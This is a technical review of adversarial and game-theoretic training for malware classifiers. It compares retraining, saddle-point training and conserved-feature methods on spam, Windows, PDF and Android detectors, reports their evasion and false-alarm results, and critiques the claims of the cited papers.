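Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, treat every malicious item in the training data as a separate adversary. The item $x_i$ is what this adversary would send if there were no detector. The learner commits to $w$, and the adversary replies with an altered item $\mathcal O(w,x_i)$. The learner minimizes

$$\mathcal L_A(w)=\sum_{y_i=-1}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),-1\big)+\sum_{y_i=1}\ell\big(f_w(\mathcal O(w,x_i)),1\big)+\delta\|w\|_p^p .$$

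Harmless items never change. In one version of the model, the adversary makes the change that gets past the detector with the least effort, if that effort is within its limit. In another, it weighs a lower score against the effort of the change.

For a linear detector, Li and Vorobeychik write this game as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Yes-or-no variables select each adversary's reply from a list of altered items, and constraints ensure that no other allowed item on the list would suit that adversary better. A complete list would have $2^n$ entries for $n$ features, so the algorithm starts with a few, solves the program, adds each adversary's best reply to the resulting detector, and repeats until it finds no new replies. Ties go in the learner's favour, as in the optimistic solution.

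This method is approximate in practice, though Li and Vorobeychik call it exact. They group the malicious items into 100 clusters to keep the program small, and they often compute the replies approximately. Even with exact replies, the stopping rule doesn't prove that the detector is the leader's best choice. The list may lack the reply the adversary would choose against some other detector, and that reply might harm the learner less than the ones on the list.

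The method is also limited to about 10 to 30 features, according to *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016). For larger problems, both papers use retraining. The learner trains a detector, computes every adversary's reply to it, adds the new replies to the training data as malicious items, and trains again. It keeps all the old replies and stops when no new ones appear.

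When retraining stops, the training data include every adversary's reply to the final detector $\bar w$. If $\mathcal L_N$ is the loss on all the original and added items, then

$$\mathcal L_A(\bar w)\le\mathcal L_N(\bar w),$$

because the right-hand side counts everything on the left plus further losses that can't be negative. The learner can therefore read off a limit on its loss against the modelled adversary. If the search for replies sometimes fails, Li and Vorobeychik add an allowance for the attacks it misses. With 1,000 malicious items and a 1% chance of failure for each, their formula allows for about 19 further errors at 95% confidence.

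They describe retraining as minimizing an upper bound on the adversarial loss, but the bound doesn't show how close the detector is to the leader's optimum. To illustrate how large the gap can be, suppose an attacker has ten malicious files and can make them look like any of five kinds of harmless file. The training data contain six harmless files of each kind, every error adds 1 to the loss, and the detector can flag or pass each kind separately.

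A leader that flags only the undisguised malware misses ten files. Catching them would require flagging all five kinds of file, which would cause 30 false alarms, so the leader accepts the ten misses. A learner that retrains after each attack ends up with the 30 false alarms. After the first attack, its training data contain ten malicious and six harmless files of the first kind, so it flags that kind. The attacker then moves to the next kind, and this repeats until the learner flags all five. At each step, the learner compares the ten new malicious files with only six harmless ones, never with the total number of false alarms.

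Removing or reweighting the added files would restore the balance between the classes, but Li and Vorobeychik note that it would also remove the guarantee. They tested their methods on spam and handwritten digits, not malware. On a spam task with 30 features, retraining performed nearly as well as the mixed-integer program, which was still usable at that size.

### Saddle-point training on Windows programs

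Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, trained neural networks on Windows programs described by 22,761 features, one for each system function that the programs in their collection call. They assume that an attacker can add function calls but can't remove any. The learner minimizes its loss on harmless programs plus the worst-case loss on malicious ones:

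$$\min_w\ \sum_{y_i=1}\ \max_{\bar x\in S(x_i)}\ell\big(f_w(\bar x),1\big)+\sum_{y_i=-1}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),-1\big),$$

where $S(x_i)$ contains every vector that has all the features of $x_i$ and possibly more. This is adversarial training with yes-or-no features. Neither the minimum nor the maximum is easy to find, so the method only approximates a solution of the game.

The researchers used 19,000 malicious and 19,000 harmless programs, and kept a fifth of each for testing. They trained five networks, each against a different attack, and then tested every network against all five attacks. One of the attacks, an older one by Grosse and colleagues, doesn't follow the saddle-point formulation. All figures in the table are percentages.

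| Attack used in training | False alarms | Malware missed without an attack | Evasion by the same attack | Highest evasion by another attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 8.1 | – | 99.7 |
| Gradient search, fixed rounding | 9.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 99.2 |
| Gradient search, random rounding | 11.8 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 35.0 |
| Several features per step | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 68.4 |
| One feature per step | 9.1 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 99.5 |
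| Grosse and colleagues | 4.3 | 14.0 | 15.6 | 69.3 |

Every network resists the attack it trained on, but most fail badly against at least one other attack. The network trained with random rounding is the most robust. It misses at most 7% of malware under any of the four saddle-point attacks, but misses 35% under the attack by Grosse and colleagues.

This network also raises the most false alarms, about 137 more than the ordinary network on the 3,800 harmless test programs. A detector that flags more files also misses less malware, so a comparison at equal false-alarm rates would have been fairer. But this can't explain most of the improvement, because the network trained with several changes per step has the same false-alarm rate as the ordinary network, and its own attack evades it only 7.6% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the ordinary one. All these false-alarm rates are too high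 for everyday use, since a rate of 8.2% means 820 false alarms on a computer with 10,000 harmless programs.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute the success of random rounding to variety, because the network that used it was trained on about four times as many different malicious vectors as the ordinary one. But a program with 100 of the listed calls has $2^{22{,}661}$ possible versions, so training covers almost none of them. The experiments also measured evasion on feature vectors rather than on rebuilt programs, and did not test the assumption that added calls leave a program working.

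If attackers really can only add features, the learner has a simpler defence, which is to use a monotonic detector, whose score never falls when a file gains a feature. The attacker's best reply is then to leave the file alone. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) develops this idea and proves a converse, that any detector attackers can't evade with the allowed changes is equivalent to a monotonic detector on some suitable set of features. The drawback is that no feature can count in a file's favour, which makes it harder to avoid false alarms.

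### Feature-space training against working files

Tong and colleagues tested whether training against feature-space attacks protects a detector from attacks that produce working files. They used four PDF detectors, all support vector machines. SL2013 and its successor Hidost classify files by their internal structure. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which classifies files by their content and metadata. One version uses numerical features and the other uses binary ones. The training data contained 5,586 malicious and 4,476 harmless files.

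The main attack, EvadeML, searches for altered files that a detector passes and that still behave maliciously in a sandbox. The researchers modelled the contest as a Stackelberg game with the detector as leader, and approximated its solution by the retraining method of Li and colleagues. They retrained each detector against EvadeML itself, and separately against a feature-space attacker who starts from a malicious vector $x^M$ and minimizes

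$$f(x)+\lambda\|x-x^M\|^2 .$$

The table shows the percentage of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML failed to find a successful evasion.

| Detector | Features | Original | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained in feature space | With conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 | 16 | 96 | 62 | 87 |
| Hidost | 961 | 2 | 98 | 70 | 100 |
| PDFRate, numerical | 135 | 2 | 96 | 100 | – |
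| PDFRate, yes-or-no | 135 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Feature-space training only partly protects the structure-based detectors but fully protects the content-based ones, although the binary version of PDFRate needed no retraining. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) states more generally that feature-space attacks are a poor proxy for practical ones, but the PDFRate results show that whether this holds depends on the features a detector uses.

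The last column adds the constraint $x_j=x_j^M$ to the feature-space attack for a small set of conserved features, which an attacker can't change without breaking the malicious function. To find these features, Tong and colleagues deleted or replaced individual objects in malicious files and checked in the sandbox whether the malicious behaviour stopped. They found eight for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for the yes-or-no version of PDFRate. They did not define any for numerical features.

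Ordinary statistical methods don't find these conserved features, because a feature can be essential to an attack without helping much to tell malicious files from harmless ones. When the researchers used a penalty on the weights to reduce SL2013 to eight features, only three of them were conserved. They had to keep 510 features to include all eight conserved ones.

The choice of conserved features also matters. Fixing only those related to JavaScript, as an expert might, raised the figure to 100% for SL2013 but only to 53% for Hidost. A detector that used only the eight conserved features resisted EvadeML completely, but it missed 11% of unaltered malware even when set to flag 4% of harmless files.

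### What the PDF detectors lose on clean files

Tong and colleagues report performance on unaltered files mainly as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random malicious file gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Most retrained detectors have an AUC above 99%, but they may still have lost performance at low false-alarm rates. A detector with an AUC of 99% could catch no malware until its false-alarm rate reached 1%.

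The curves show that feature-space training clearly reduces Hidost's detection rate when the false-alarm rate is below 1%, and the numerical PDFRate has a similar loss below about 1.5%. Fixing the conserved features recovers much of the lost detection. Retraining on EvadeML does even better on clean files, with an AUC above 99.9% for both structural detectors. The researchers don't compare evasion at one fixed false-alarm rate, so the percentages in the table may favour detectors that flag more files.

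### Attacks the PDF detectors had not met

Detectors trained on EvadeML often failed against other attacks. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose which features to add, evaded most of them every time. The detectors trained in feature space with conserved features fixed caught every altered sample. However, MalGAN produces feature vectors rather than files, so this result is weak evidence about how the detectors would handle working files.

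Tong and colleagues wrote their own attack, which produces real files. It exploits a flaw in how PDFRate reads a file to hide the conserved features from it. A detector based only on those features caught none of these files. The numerical PDFRate retrained on EvadeML caught about 30%, while the feature-space version caught all of them. The yes-or-no PDFRate trained with conserved features fixed still caught 98%, even though its training had assumed that an attacker couldn't change the features this attack hid.

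Another attack, which puts malicious content into harmless files, also defeated most of the detectors trained on EvadeML. Against this attack, Hidost did nearly 20 percentage points better after training with conserved features fixed than when it used only conserved features.

One possible explanation is that EvadeML edits files in a characteristic way that a detector can learn to recognize, while a feature-space attacker tries a wider range of changes. The amount of training may also have contributed. To save time, the researchers generated EvadeML attacks from only 40 malicious files, whereas their general procedure attacks every malicious file in the training data. A test with equal numbers of malicious files would show how much of the difference comes from the kind of attack.

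### Windows and Android detectors in 2025 and 2026

Repeated retraining is still the usual way to apply a game model to malware. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) model the contest between attacker and defender over Windows programs as a bilevel optimisation problem, and approximate its solution by alternating attack and defence. In each round, an automated attacker alters the malicious training files to get past the current detector. The defender, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees), then trains on the original files and all the altered files that have evaded detection so far.

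The trials used a separate detector for each of three malware families, built using 250 malicious and 250 harmless files per family. The table shows the percentage of malicious test files that evaded detection.

| Family | Ordinary training | One round of retraining | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Strab | 77.4 | 45.3 | 1.9 |
| DCRat | 96.0 | 90.0 | 0 |

One round of training stopped most attacks for Mokes but almost none for DCRat. In the PDF trial, EvadeML began to fail against SL2013 only after about six rounds. Both results suggest that training a detector once on a batch of attacks is a poor test of how it will perform when the attacker adapts.

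Jurečková and colleagues describe the final detectors as having "near-total immunity", which is too strong for such small tests. The percentages imply about 50 malicious test files per family, and even if none of them evades detection, the true evasion rate could be as high as about 6%. Jurečková and colleagues also report that the average number of queries needed to evade the Strab detector rose from 31 to 3,118, but the second figure apparently comes from the only file that succeeded.

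The trial produced no false alarms for Mokes or DCRat and apparently one for Strab, but it used only about 50 harmless test files per family, too few to show whether a detector would meet a strict limit on false alarms. A 2025 competition for Android detectors set such a limit at 1%. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes an entry built for these rules, which passes each app through a fixed sequence of detectors, any of which can decide the verdict. The entry relies on several different detectors being hard to fool at once, and does not compute an equilibrium.

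Jurečková and colleagues also claim to have reached an approximate Nash equilibrium, because the evasion rate had stopped changing. But a stable rate isn't enough to show this. In the DCRat results, the attacker produced a full batch of 155 successful attacks in each of three rounds and then none, so its success rate had been stable while the defence was still failing. An evasion rate of zero is better evidence. If the detector makes no errors on the training files and no allowed change can fool it, neither player can do better on those files. But the automated attacker tries only some of the allowed changes, so the rate may be zero only because it missed the ones that work.

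The evaluation used the same attack program as the training. Given how the detectors trained on EvadeML performed against other attacks, the low evasion rates may not hold against an attacker with different tools.

Jurečková and colleagues also describe NashAE, a 2025 detector by Zhuang and colleagues that combines several models to find malware in encrypted network traffic. NashAE approximates a Nash equilibrium of a minimax game by splitting the game into two sequential decision problems and searching for good solutions to each.

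For Android, *DMLDroid* (2025) likewise says that most current defences rely on adversarial training and retraining. It cites a detector whose accuracy fell from 98.6% to 47.7% under attack and whose developers also turned to retraining.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tests detectors that update themselves as malware changes, following them over five monthly updates. Adversarial training on the older, labelled data was essential for resisting feature-space attacks. Against an attack that modifies the program file, it added little robustness and severely reduced detection of unaltered malware. The detector without any special defence already resisted this attack surprisingly well, possibly because the features it learns while adapting are less sensitive to small local changes in a file.
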